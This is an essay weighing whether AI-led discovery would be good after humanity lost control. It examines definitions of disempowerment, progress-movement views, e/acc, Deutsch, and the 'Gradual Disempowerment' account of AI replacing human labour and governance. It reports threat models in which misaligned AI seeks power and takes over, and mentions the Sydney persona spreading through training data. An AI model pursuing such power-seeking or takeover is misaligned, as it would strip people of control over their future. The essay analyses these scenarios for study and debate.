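# Would a future of continued discovery be good if humanity had lost control of it?

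## What is the question, and what would it mean for humanity to be disempowered?

Suppose that over ten years artificial intelligence (AI) systems make the discoveries that human scientists would have needed a century to make. They cure most cancers, settle old conjectures in mathematics and make energy cheap. People live long and comfortable lives, and the systems treat them well. The systems also run the laboratories, the large companies, the ministries and the armies, and people can no longer change where their civilisation is going, even if everyone on Earth wants to.

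By output and by knowledge, it is the best decade on record, but many people who care about progress would still hesitate to call it progress. Some would want to know whether anybody understood the discoveries. Others would object to the loss of control even if everything else went well. Someone who cares only whether people ended up better off would be satisfied.

This disagreement is partly about values and partly about words. "Progress" and "disempowerment" each have several meanings, and someone who doesn't distinguish them can reach almost any conclusion about whether such a future would be good.

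### What "progress" covers

Growth is an increase in an economy's total output, whoever or whatever receives it. New equipment that one AI-run firm buys from another counts towards output, just as a family's new car does. Technological advance is an improvement in what people or machines can make and do, and scientific discovery is new knowledge of how the world works. Moral progress is an improvement in how beings treat one another.

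These are easily confused because they often rise together, but history has plenty of cases where one rose without another. An economy whose population doubles can double its output with no new technique and no gain for the average person. Thomas Newcomen had a steam engine pumping water out of a mine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot laid the foundations of the science of heat engines. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem added nothing noticeable to anyone's output. In 2020 the world economy shrank by about 3% while researchers produced the first mRNA vaccines in under a year. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was a real technical advance, and it made slavery more profitable across the American South. Britain's ending of slavery in Jamaica in the 1830s was moral progress, even though the island's sugar output fell afterward.

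People mostly discuss science and technology together when they argue about AI, so "discovery" can mean both new scientific or mathematical knowledge and the technology based on it.

Philosophers distinguish between instrumental and final value. A thing has instrumental value because of what it leads to, as a bus ticket does when it gets you to a friend's house. It has final value (many writers say "intrinsic") if it is worth having for its own sake, as an afternoon with the friend is. The afternoon could have both kinds of value if the friend also lent you a car. A new vaccine plainly has instrumental value, but it is harder to say whether the knowledge behind it would be worth having if it helped nobody. The same question applies to control over the future, which people might want only as a safeguard against bad treatment or also for its own sake.

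### Three ways to lose power

Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, examines what it would mean for humanity to be disempowered in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). He begins by observing that "power" has more than one meaning, so people can lose it in more than one way.

One person has power over another to the extent that they can get the other to do things they otherwise wouldn't. This power can be benign, as in an example Bales borrows of an honourable basketball coach who decides the training and positions with the team's consent and for the team's good. Bales calls this kind of power domination when it is illegitimate. Power can also mean the capacity to do things, above all to build a good life by finding food and shelter, making friends and doing something meaningful. Bales calls the loss of that capacity incapacitation. His last category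 is disenfranchisement, in which humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

In the opening case, people are completely disenfranchised but not incapacitated. If anything, they can do more than before, because one party can gain the capacity to do things without another losing it. Bales gives the example of a researcher who cures cancer and gains wealth while everybody else gains health.

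Whether AI rule would count as domination depends on the definition. On one view that Bales discusses, power over people is domination unless its holder uses it for their benefit. Machines that looked after people for people's sake would not be dominating them, but machines that kept people content merely to avoid trouble would be, even if both treated people identically. On a stricter view, which Bales traces to the political philosopher Philip Pettit, the ability to control others illegitimately is enough, whether or not anybody uses it, so even the kindest AI rulers would probably be dominating people.

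Here, unqualified "disempowerment" means that humanity as a whole permanently loses the ability to decide its own future, whether or not people survive or live well. This is the sense that matters most for the question of progress, and it is close to what Bales calls disenfranchisement, but permanent.

"Humanity as a whole" needs some care, because Bales counts even the whims of a single human dictator as human influence over civilisation. If one man used obedient machines to rule everyone else, humanity would therefore not be disempowered in this sense, although nearly everyone alive would be powerless. That result is uncomfortable, but I think it is useful to state openly, because losing human control is different from losing democratic control.

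A sceptic might reply that humanity never steered anything and so has no control to lose. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) mention this reply in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, and their definition of control helps to answer it. Being in control means being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and it comes in degrees and at different levels. A person can, for example, lose control of a household budget and keep control of a career. Humanity has never chosen its course by a single deliberate decision, but people have banned chemicals, ended wars and overthrown governments. In the opening case, they could do none of this against the machines' wishes.

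### How control could go, and whether it could come back

Bales confines his paper to takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power. He mentions in passing another route, in which people deploy AI so widely that the world becomes too complex for them to understand or steer. This is close to what other writers call gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people step by step in the economy, culture and government. Zvi points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that "gradual" is meant in contrast to a sudden coup, and that the whole process might still take only a few years.

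How quickly humanity loses control is separate from whether people consent to it. A takeover is forced, while a handover, a deliberate transfer of control to AI systems that people judge trustworthy, is chosen, even if it happens in an afternoon. A step-by-step loss of control fits neither description well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes people and institutions passing decisions to automated systems because the systems seem more capable or reliable. Each transfer may be reasonable, but together they weaken the institutions through which people could object, and they lead to an overall result that nobody chose.

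Ordinary delegation can be reversed. A parliament that lets an independent central bank set interest rates can take that decision back by passing a law. For Sienicki and Sienicki, permanent disempowerment requires that people lose both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic means of restoring it. They add that a low estimated chance of recovery does not show that recovery is impossible. The people in the opening case might therefore be unable to tell whether their loss of influence was permanent, because a world with a hidden way back and a world with none could look the same from inside for a long time.

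### Comfort or oppression

How well the machines treat people is a separate question, and a 2024 dispute shows what happens when a definition of disempowerment leaves it open. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung (2025) sets out five premises. By 2100 people will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity, and if they can, somebody will. Some of this AI will be misaligned, meaning that its goals will differ from those its designers intended. The misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, because control and resources help with almost any goal. AI that is capable of disempowering humanity and tries to do so will succeed. This last premise is nearly true by definition, since Dung calls an AI "capable" only if it would succeed when it tried.

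Dung defines permanent disempowerment as any condition in which humanity is permanently unable to determine its own future. He compares it to the position of chimpanzees, whose living conditions depend on human goals they have no say in. He thinks extinction is the most likely form of disempowerment, but the definition also covers much milder outcomes.

Matthew Barnett took up this point in a comment on Leong (2024), which introduced Dung's paper to the Effective Altruism Forum under the same title, *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. Barnett asked readers to compare two futures. In one, humans receive less than 1% of world income but are treated well and have a high standard of living. In the other, AI systems keep humans in perpetual poverty and oppression. Dung's term "disempowerment" covers both. Barnett considered the first future acceptable and more or less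 the default outcome. He criticized the paper for showing that something in a broad range of outcomes could happen and then implying that it would be bad.

Humanity could plausibly lose control and still be prosperous. If total output grew a thousandfold and humans received 1% of it, their combined income would be ten times today's world income.

Dung replied that he could have explained his notion more clearly. He had mainly meant oppression or extinction, and he thought the ambiguity mattered only for the premise that misaligned AI would try to disempower humanity. Someone who expects AI systems to compromise with humans should find the prosperous version much more likely than the oppressive one. Barnett expects such compromise because he thinks war usually costs more than trade. Another commenter, Wei Dai, answered that economists don't agree on why wars happen, and that one could start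 just because humans irrationally overestimated their chances against the AI systems and held out for more than the systems would grant.

Barnett's objection succeeds against any argument that moves from "disempowered" to "badly off" without a further step. But it establishes less than he wants, because people's share of income doesn't determine their share of decisions. Voters may own a small part of a country's wealth and still pass laws that bind its owners, while a rich man's child may live in luxury without making any of the decisions. Barnett describes how much money humans would have and how they would be treated, but not who would decide, which is what Dung's definition was about. Whether comfort would make up for losing control remains open.

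Humanity could lose control and still live comfortably, for several reasons. *Levels of Doom*, an online essay, raises the possibility that AI systems will care about humanity just enough to preserve it, but disempower it anyway. Bales imagines people keeping most of Earth's resources while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a galaxy-wide civilisation. The AI systems might spare Earth out of mild concern, or because people held weapons that made an attack not worthwhile. People would govern their small part of the galaxy well but have no say in nearly everything else. Bales leaves somewhat open whether to call this disempowerment, because he finds it hard to separate the choice of word from the judgement that the outcome is undesirable.

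### Five test futures

Five imagined futures help to keep these differences apart. In each of them the arrangement lasts.

| Future | Who decides | Discovery | Who is there to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-led progress | People | Continues | People, increasingly well off |
| Human-led stagnation | People | Almost stops | People, at about today's standard of living |
| Comfortable disempowerment | AI systems | Continues | People, rich and well treated |
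| Conscious AI successors | AI systems | Continues | AI systems that can enjoy their lives; no people |
| Unconscious machines | AI systems | Continues | Nobody |

The opening case is comfortable disempowerment. We can isolate the value of control by comparing this case with human-led progress, provided that people are equally well off in both. If we compare it with human-led stagnation, we have to choose between control and the combination of discovery and wealth. Anyone who thinks discovery is good no matter who makes it should see some value even in the world of unconscious machines, where research continues but no one is there to appreciate it. Those who value discovery only for the beings it helps should see no value in that world, and should then explain whether discovery that helps conscious AI successors would be as good as discovery that helps people.

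### Would any of these be an existential catastrophe?

Writers on the long-term future often use the term "existential catastrophe", which broadly means an event that permanently destroys most of the value that future could have had. The two best-known definitions are narrower, and they can classify the same future differently.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought "existential risk" into this debate in 2002. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* gives both his earlier definition and a later one, in which such a risk threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or a permanent and drastic loss of that life's potential for desirable development. Toby Ord, also a philosopher, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In *The Precipice* (2020), he includes worlds that survive but are permanently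 locked into failure.

The conscious AI successors began on Earth and are intelligent, so if machines can count as life, Bostrom's first condition for an existential catastrophe is not met. If their civilisation also develops in a desirable way, his second is not met either, and no existential catastrophe has occurred even though every human is gone. On Ord's wording, the same future looks like a total loss if "humanity" means only *Homo sapiens*, but he uses the word more broadly. *Existential risks are not just about humanity* quotes his explanation that he centres the definition on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and that if we give rise to new kinds of moral agents, "humanity" should include them. With that addition, the successors might carry humanity's potential forward. Whether they could belong to "humanity" is a separate dispute.

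Ord's addition depends on moral agency, which is different from consciousness. It would not cover a successor that felt joy and pain but could not respond to moral reasons. The world of unconscious machines raises the opposite difficulty. Its inhabitants are intelligent and come from Earth, and Bostrom's first condition does not explicitly require that anybody feel anything. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys several definitions of the term. One that she considers, as quoted in a forum discussion of the paper, refers to the premature extinction of intelligent and sentient life. The word "sentient" makes the world of unconscious machines a catastrophe under that definition.

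Neither Bostrom's definition nor Ord's settles whether comfortable disempowerment is an existential catastrophe without a view about what is good. People survive and civilisation does not collapse, so the answer depends on whether the development is "desirable", or whether humanity's potential includes deciding for itself. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* argues more generally that a definition in terms of human extinction has objective criteria, while Bostrom's longer one is normative throughout. Anyone who calls the opening case an existential catastrophe has therefore already made a value judgement and should give reasons for it.

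Human-led stagnation could count as existential under either definition if it lasted forever, even though people would remain in charge, because much of what they might have done would never happen. But people who still control their future can resume research, so the loss becomes permanent only if they never do.

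## Do defenders of progress value growth in itself or for the people it benefits?

Whether the opening case would be a triumph or a catastrophe depends on why growth and discovery were worth wanting before machines took them over. The people who have argued about this most belong to or are close to the progress movement, also called progress studies, a group of writers and organisations that study and promote scientific, technological and economic advance. Most of them wrote with human-run economies in mind, so readers usually have to work out what these writers' principles imply about the five test futures.

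Defenders of progress largely agree about two of the five futures. They all welcome human-led progress and regard lasting stagnation as a serious loss, even with people in charge. They disagree about the other three, in which AI systems decide.

### Progress as people's power to shape their lives

Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, writes in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* that science, technology and industry are good "not in themselves" but because they promote human well-being and flourishing.

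If so, the value of growth depends on whether it improves people's lives, and Crawford admits that the evidence is awkward. Canada's output per person rose about thirtyfold between 1820 and 2022. Yet surveys in several rich countries show people no happier than they were a few decades ago, although their economies have kept growing. Scholars still argue over these data. In *Why happiness is not the best indicator of well-being*, the fourth chapter of his manifesto, Crawford accepts the data for the sake of argument but denies that happiness is the right measure. He thinks people live well when they choose good values and achieve them, and that a value can be anything from a new car to a marriage or a habit of honesty.

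He also has a separate reason for his view, which may answer a sceptic who suspects him of changing the goal because growth had failed to achieve it. It comes from watching his baby daughter. Adults fed her, bathed her, carried her from room to room and came when she cried. If comfort were the goal of life, her life had already peaked, but she wanted to crawl off her clean white mat and pull clothes out of drawers.

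The baby's position resembles comfortable disempowerment, except that she was going to grow up. The resemblance is more troubling for Crawford because of what he says about agency, the power to choose goals and act on them. In an earlier chapter, *Surrender of the Gods*, he describes the history of progress as humanity taking its fate out of the gods' hands and into its own. He writes that the greatest praise he can bestow on material progress is that it has given people this agency.

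Crawford has in mind both individual and collective agency, which usually rise together. A woman who no longer hauls water from a well can take a job or learn to dance, and humanity as a whole can dam a river or end smallpox. Under comfortable disempowerment, individual agency could survive and even grow, because people would have more money and free time than ever, but collective agency would be gone. Humanity would again be subject to powers it could not control, although these would do it less harm than drought and smallpox did. Crawford could consistently say that people in this future had good lives, but he could hardly call it a success for progress as he describes it.

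He is stricter about futures without people. He calls his position radical anthropocentrism, meaning that humans are at the centre of morality and everything else has value through them. On his view, even animal welfare counts because people sympathise with animals. The future of conscious AI successors has no people left to sympathise, so he must deny that it contains anything good, however much the successors enjoy it.

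Crawford's arguments don't fully support his conclusion. He says that nature can't have value for its own sake because it is not one thing with goals, since what helps the zebra harms the lion. This might show that nature as a whole has no interests, but it doesn't show that a zebra has none, and an AI successor would have goals too. In *Chapter 3, Ode to Man*, he reveres humans because they can explain the universe, cooperate on a vast scale and criticise themselves, but machines might do all of that. He acknowledges that many of his colleagues don't share his radical version, and that some of them give moral weight to all sentient experience. Those colleagues could welcome conscious successors, but neither they nor Crawford would have a reason to welcome unconscious machines.

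### Why Cowen lets growth stand in for other goods

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argues in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) that societies should maximise sustainable economic growth, with very few exceptions. He defends growth mostly for what it brings, although he can sound as if he values it for its own sake.

In *The Case for the Longer Term*, an essay on the book, Cowen starts from a standard problem in economics, which is that almost every policy helps some people and hurts others, and economists have no agreed way to add up the gains and losses. The problem nearly disappears when he compares Denmark today with the Denmark of 1930, because virtually everyone would be better off in Denmark today. If a much richer society is better for nearly everybody, then policies that lead to one are good, even if nobody can settle the smaller disputes over who gains and who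 loses.

Because growth compounds, an economy that grows two percentage points a year faster will, after 55.5 years, be about three times as rich as it would otherwise have been (1.02^55.5 ≈ 3). Cowen also holds that the well-being of people in the far future matters just as much as that of people today. Small differences in the growth rate then matter more than almost anything a government could do for people today.

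Tyler Cowen proposes a broader measure of output, Wealth Plus, because gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure, leaves out much of what people care about. Schwarz (2019), in *The Clear and Comprehensive Case for Growth*, quotes his definition of Wealth Plus as "the total amount of value produced over a certain time period". It includes the goods and services in GDP and adds leisure, household work and environmental amenities. A country could therefore lower its Wealth Plus while raising its GDP, for example by overworking its people and polluting its rivers.

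Cowen sets two limits on the pursuit of growth. Human rights, which he treats as close to absolute, come before it, and growth has to last. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)*, Wiblin asked why he stressed faster growth over making sure growth never fell to zero. Cowen answered that "sustainable" already covered this. He added that growth often makes a society safer, since a country that stays poor may not be able to defend itself. That example assumes that the growing economy belongs to the people who need defending.

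Critics have found Wealth Plus hard to define. A Cato Institute reviewer objects that Cowen assumes everyone will agree on what it means, when economists have shown how hard it is to combine many people's preferences into one consistent ranking. A reviewer in the magazine Comment complains that the concept keeps changing as Cowen adds attributes to it. These complaints are fair, and they matter more once AI systems enter the economy. "Value produced" has to be value to someone, and the definition does not specify who counts, so it leaves open whether an AI system's leisure should be included in the total.

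The larger difficulty is that growth is only a proxy for the things Cowen values. He is a pluralist who believes that happiness, justice, beauty and truth all matter and that none reduces to the others. He recommends growth because richer societies have tended to have more of all of them. He told Wiblin that the whole point of wealth is to make diversity and choice possible. But his evidence comes from societies in which people earn the wages and buy the goods. If machines made and used most of Denmark's output, the Danish economy could grow tenfold without changing the lives of Danes.

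Comfortable disempowerment avoids that problem because people in it are rich, and it would score very well on Wealth Plus. Whether Cowen must call it good then depends on the scope of the rights in his theory, which he deliberately leaves open. A right of peoples to govern themselves would rule it out, but a right against torture would not. Cowen does have some grounds to reject the dullest version. When Wiblin asked him about harmless drugs that made life ten times more enjoyable, he said that he didn't want the whole world to become lotus eaters. That objection would not apply to a varied, busy and well-read humanity under machine rule.

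Cowen says less about humanity's successors. He writes that he specifies the benefits of growth for human beings and gives little guidance on how to weigh them against the claims of animals, which leaves the claims of conscious machines just as open. But he is also a pluralist who says that truth and beauty can matter beyond their place in anyone's preferences or happiness. Someone who took that literally could find something to value even among unconscious machines, if truth can matter with nobody there to know it. Cowen doesn't say whether he would go that far.

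### What "growth is progress" means

In October 2023 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which Fortune (2023) described as a defence of infinite growth and libertarian capitalism. He writes that "growth is progress", which on its face is the claim that Cowen avoids. If growth and progress are the same thing, an economy of unconscious machines progresses whenever its output rises.

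The rest of the sentence suggests something milder. Andreessen goes on to list what growth leads to: vitality, the expansion of life, increasing knowledge and higher well-being. This doesn't rule out that growth is also good in itself, but he offers no reason for wanting it other than these effects. Soon afterwards he writes that everything good is "downstream of growth". Taken literally, this makes growth the cause of good things and not one of them, since growth can't be downstream of itself.

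*Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*, a newsletter essay defending Andreessen, quotes his explanation that his philosophy is material "to open the aperture on how we may choose to live". This is close to Crawford's view that wealth lets people pursue their own goals. "Growth is progress" therefore works better as a slogan about what growth does for people than as a claim that growth is valuable in itself.

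The manifesto also takes human control for granted. Andreessen expects the population to reach 50 billion or more and to settle other planets, and he calls humans "the apex predator", as Jones (2023) reports. So he should not count the world of unconscious machines as progress, however fast it grows. The phrase "expansion of life" might include conscious successors, if machines can be alive, but he also speaks of "becoming fully human". Comfortable disempowerment would deliver the abundance he wants, and individuals might have more choice than ever about how to live, but humans would no longer be the apex predator.

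### From thermodynamics to a duty

Andreessen ends his manifesto with a list of "patron saints" that includes Beff Jezos and bayeslord, the pseudonyms of two founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc). This online movement wants technology and AI to advance as fast as possible. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), the two founders try to ground this wish in physics.

They begin with the physicist Jeremy England's work on dissipative adaptation. When energy flows through matter, as sunlight flows through the chemistry of a warm pond, the matter can sometimes rearrange itself so that it absorbs more of the energy and gives more of it off as heat. A theorem in the background compares the probability of a sequence of microscopic events with the probability of the same sequence running backwards:

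P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy the process produces, roughly a measure of how much it disperses energy, and k is a constant. The ratio grows exponentially with ΔS, so the more entropy a process produces, the less likely it is to reverse.

Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. Life does this by copying itself, so they regard evolution as a special case of this tendency. In their account, intelligence helps living things find resources faster than evolution could, and consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain threshold. People then form "meta-organisms", such as firms and states, which compete for resources. They describe capitalism as the intelligence of the whole, sending energy wherever civilisation can use it.

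They next argue that no one should try to steer. A theorem of the statistician R. A. Fisher holds that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more, but planners tend to suppress variation because uniform societies are easier to manage. Planners also rely on models too simple for a chaotic world. Effective accelerationists therefore think it is better to let the system adapt and to speed it up. They aim to follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations. They have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", because most free energy lies beyond Earth and they think intelligence will need non-biological bodies to reach it.

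The physics doesn't support the first step. The theorem compares a process with its own reversal and does not rank all possible futures, so a process that is very hard to undo, such as a forest fire, need not be common.

Even if the physics were right, the fact that the universe tends towards something would not by itself make it good. A reader's comment below *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* illustrates this with a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. A defender could reply that a cured patient will capture more energy. But by that reasoning, the doctor should estimate how much more before treating her, and the estimate might count against treating an elderly patient.

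The notes move from entropy to utility without explaining how one leads to the other. Early on, adapted matter captures free energy and converts it "to more entropy". By the time the notes state the movement's aim, civilisations convert free energy "to utility". Entropy is a physical quantity, and an explosion can produce a lot of it without creating anything worth having. "Utility", by contrast, suggests that somebody benefits.

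A duty to help the universe produce greater intelligence is also odd. If that outcome were certain, people's help would be unnecessary. If it is uncertain, people have a real choice, and the greater likelihood of one outcome is not a reason to choose it.

A better version of e/acc would drop the appeal to the universe's will and rest openly on the view that intelligence and consciousness are good, so there should be more of them. Parts of the text support this reading, such as the talk of carrying "the light of consciousness/intelligence" to the stars and the description of life and intelligence as a very special state of matter. Physics would then only help people work out how to spread something they already had reason to value. This is a respectable moral view, shared by many who have no interest in thermodynamics, but its central premise needs a defence that entropy can't provide.

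The choice of version matters in the case of unconscious machines. Jezos and bayeslord say nobody needs to worry about "zombie" intelligence because conscious intelligence would outcompete it in evolution. Their only support for this prediction is the assumption that consciousness comes with higher intelligence. If zombies turned out to be better at capturing energy, someone who follows the universe's will would have to call their victory good, while someone who values consciousness would have to call it a disaster and stop following the universe.

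On either version, the conscious successors are a good outcome, perhaps the best of the five if they spread furthest. Comfortable disempowerment would be acceptable as long as growth continued. The loss of human control matters little in itself, since the authors think nobody can steer a civilisation well. They might still object to a single AI planner, for the same reasons they object to a ministry.

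### Persons defined by what they can explain

The physicist David Deutsch also cares little about biology, but for a different reason. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that the growth of knowledge has no built-in limit. By knowledge he mainly means good explanations, which account for what people observe and are hard to change while still accounting for it. He thinks that problems will always arise, but that people can solve any that the laws of physics don't make insoluble, if they learn how.

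Deutsch argues that humans are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. He compares this to the universality of computers. A pocket calculator does a few fixed tasks, while a general-purpose computer with enough memory can run any program that another computer can. Deutsch thinks there is a similar jump between creatures with a fixed repertoire and creatures that can create new explanations, and he calls anything that can create them a person. Crawford borrows the phrase "universal explainers" to praise humanity, but Deutsch's definition of a person applies regardless of species. In Deutsch's view, an AI that could create explanations would be a person, and forcing it to serve humans would be slavery.

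Deutsch therefore has no reason to value the successors' world less because its inhabitants are machines. If they keep explaining things, the open-ended project he values continues. He could still condemn how they replaced humanity, since killing humans to do it would be murder on his view. Whether people may reasonably prefer that humans inherit the future is a separate question.

Comfortable disempowerment fits his outlook badly, even though discovery continues. He puts great weight on correcting errors, and he follows the philosopher Karl Popper in judging political institutions by whether people can remove bad rulers and policies without violence. In this future, humans are still persons who can find fault with how things are going, but they can no longer do anything about it. However wise the machines are, some of the persons in that civilisation have lost the power to correct the rest.

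The future with unconscious machines is a harder case for him. He tentatively assumes that consciousness comes with the ability to create explanations, so he may doubt that this future is possible. If it is possible, his definition would count the machines as persons even though they never felt anything. Someone who shares his enthusiasm for knowledge would then have to decide whether persons matter because they create explanations or because they have experiences.

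### Output that nobody wants

Apart from the more literal readings of e/acc, then, these writers value growth for something else, and there is a general argument that they are right to. Economists measure output by multiplying the quantity of each final good or service by its price and adding up the results:

Y = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃ + …

A loaf of bread counts toward economic output because somebody is willing to pay for it. A machine that made a million left shoes a day would add nothing unless somebody had a use for them. Output is therefore the total of things that somebody wants, weighted by how much they will pay, and there seems to be no reason to value it if nobody wants those things.

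Cowen compares a healthy economy to the Crusonia plant, which the economist Frank Knight imagined as a plant that keeps growing for ever. In Conversations with Tyler he likens it to an apple tree whose seeds produce more apple trees. Such a plant would be immensely valuable to people who could eat the apples, but on a planet with nobody to eat them it would be only a spreading forest.

An economy of unconscious machines could make steel only to build more steel mills. Because new mills count as investment, output could rise by 10% every year and be more than a hundred times larger after fifty years, which would be the greatest boom on record. But all the steel would go into making more steel, whereas in a human economy some of it eventually goes into things people use, such as bridges and bicycles.

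An opponent could point out that the machines do want the steel in a sense, since they place orders and outbid one another, which is why the steel has a price. The argument therefore requires a stronger standard than market demand, namely that output matters only when it serves a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally, for instance because it can suffer or enjoy its life. Even human demand sometimes fails to meet this standard. An addict's tenth packet of cigarettes adds to output but probably makes the addict worse off.

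The repaired argument rules out the unconscious steel economy but gives no special status to humans. If conscious AI successors enjoyed the bridges and bicycles, their output would have the same kind of value as ours. Crawford needs a further argument to exclude them, and his remarks about nature don't provide one.

The best reply is that growth may produce things that are good whether or not they benefit anyone. Knowledge is the obvious candidate, and complexity is another. Eli Dourado, responding to Cowen, calls economic growth sublime. He describes Earth as an irradiated rock that came to life and eventually developed sex, language, farming and a global economy full of drama. He also wonders whether humanity is just the material from which more advanced artificial life will build itself, and he is eager to find out. Someone moved by this might think a universe with such a civilisation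 in it is better than one of bare rock, even if nobody is there to admire it.

Dourado doesn't go so far. He wants people to find growth beautiful partly because he thinks it is good for them, and he wants faster growth so that he can see more of the story before he dies. The philosopher Agnes Callard asked him whether he was really hoping that the age of growth would end soon, so that something better could follow. Her question suggests that he loves what happens next in the story more than growth as such.

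Even if knowledge and complexity are good in themselves, it doesn't follow that growth is. Output and knowledge can each rise without the other, and on this view growth is valuable only because it pays for laboratories and telescopes. Anyone who values complexity also has to say which kinds are valuable, since tumours and tax codes are complex too.

The reply shows that growth could be valuable only as a means and still be worth having in a world where it benefits nobody, if it led to knowledge and knowledge were valuable without a beneficiary. The question in this section's title leaves out that possibility. To rule it out, a defender of Crawford's view has to show that knowledge is worthless unless someone understands or uses it, which is a separate dispute.

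One remaining argument is that upward movement is good in itself. Crawford believes that a good life is one of constant achievement, and many people would rather have a life that starts badly and improves than one with the same joys in the opposite order. Perhaps the same is true of a civilisation. But in these cases somebody's life is getting better. The steel economy also grows from year to year, yet it is hard to think of anyone or anything that would be better off if it boomed than if it slumped.

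## Could science and growth continue after people had lost control?

An economy that booms for nobody's benefit may not be possible, even though it is easy to imagine. Every economy so far has relied on people to do the work and buy the products, and until very recently people made every discovery. If growth and research can't do without people, both would soon stop after people lost control, and nobody would need to decide whether continued discovery without human control was good.

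### Why institutions serve people at all

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how people could lose control while growth continues. It begins by explaining why economies, cultures and governments mostly give people what they want. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that none of these systems can run without human work and thought, so whoever runs them has to keep people fed, educated and more or less willing. According to the paper, this second safeguard is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

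Wages give people a share of what the economy produces. About 60% of American output goes to paying workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. People can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want the money, and the buyers have money because someone pays for their work. Earlier machines took over tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. An AI that matched people at nearly all mental work would leave them much less to move on to.

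Firms would have strong reasons to use it. A company that kept people in its important decisions would be slower than its rivals, and it would bear the costs of safety rules, minimum wages and social security, which don't apply to software. Training might decline before the jobs did, since few students will spend ten years preparing for work they expect a machine to take. The early stages could still feel like a boom. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and collapse shortly before automation is complete.

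Economists commonly object that people can always find some work at some wage, even alongside machines that do everything better. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, accepts this in principle. But he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that hiring people might be more trouble than it was worth. He compared them to 12-year-olds, whom firms don't want to hire even at a dollar an hour. He expects that putting a human surgeon in charge of an operation will eventually look as irresponsible as handing a child the scalpel on Take Your Kid to Work Day.

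Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers who depend on skilled workers have a reason to build schools, and those who depend on soldiers have to consider which orders they might refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear to today's rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and so have less need to listen to their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position, and if it also had automated police and soldiers, it would have less to fear from a revolt. Elections might continue while ministers relied on AI systems to advise them, draft laws and interpret existing ones.

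The argument about culture is the hardest to pin down. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected both violence and sex. The sect no longer exists, although a crusade against it contributed to its disappearance. If AI systems wrote and passed on most of a culture, a harmful idea could outlast the people it harmed.

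The paper gives one small real case, a moody and sometimes hostile character called Sydney that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out something like Sydney in models from other companies. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it so easily.

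### How one loss leads to the next

Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on a healthy government to repair a failing economy, or on public opinion to restrain a bad government, can make things worse. Suppose automation ends most people's wages, and the government replaces them with a basic income funded by taxing AI profits. Everybody can eat, but people now depend for their income on a government that no longer needs their taxes, so they have less influence over it. Meanwhile the companies that gain from automation can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

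Unlike Dung's argument about misaligned AI, this argument doesn't require any AI system to want power or disobey anyone. Each system could do exactly what its owner asked while society as a whole changed in ways nobody had chosen.

Duvenaud says the biggest reason for hope is that people with honest AI advisers would see a loss of control coming. But he has two doubts. People can foresee a disaster and still fail to coordinate against it, as many did before the First World War. And a government might not let its citizens have AI that is good at organising protests against it.

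The account's weakness is that it identifies pressures without measuring them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that it includes the feedback that makes matters worse but not the feedback that would slow the process. Societies react to new technology, and millions of people who had lost their jobs would organise, vote and fight back. Sienicki and Sienicki also deny that dependence on AI must end in disempowerment.

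These criticisms are a good reason not to treat the outcome as inevitable, but they don't show that resistance would succeed. Its chances would depend heavily on timing. A general strike is a serious threat while power stations need staff, but not once they can run without them. Duvenaud himself doubts that the process would stay gradual to the end. He thinks people will most likely lose influence gradually for a while, then lose the rest in a coup or some other sudden takeover.

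### Growth for growth's sake

Duvenaud says that the outcome would probably look like "growth for growth's sake". This could happen without anybody wanting it. For example, two automated firms might start at the same size and both earn a 20% annual return on their capital. If one reinvested all its profits and the other paid half of them to its human shareholders, the first would grow 20% a year and the second 10%. After 50 years the first would be about 78 times as large as the second, and most of the economy would consist of firms like it.

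In Wiblin's highlights of the interview, Duvenaud describes the likely winners of such a contest as "locust-like beings" that like growth for its own sake. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that builds vast computing centres to run calculations no human understands, for purposes no human cares about, while official figures show superb growth.

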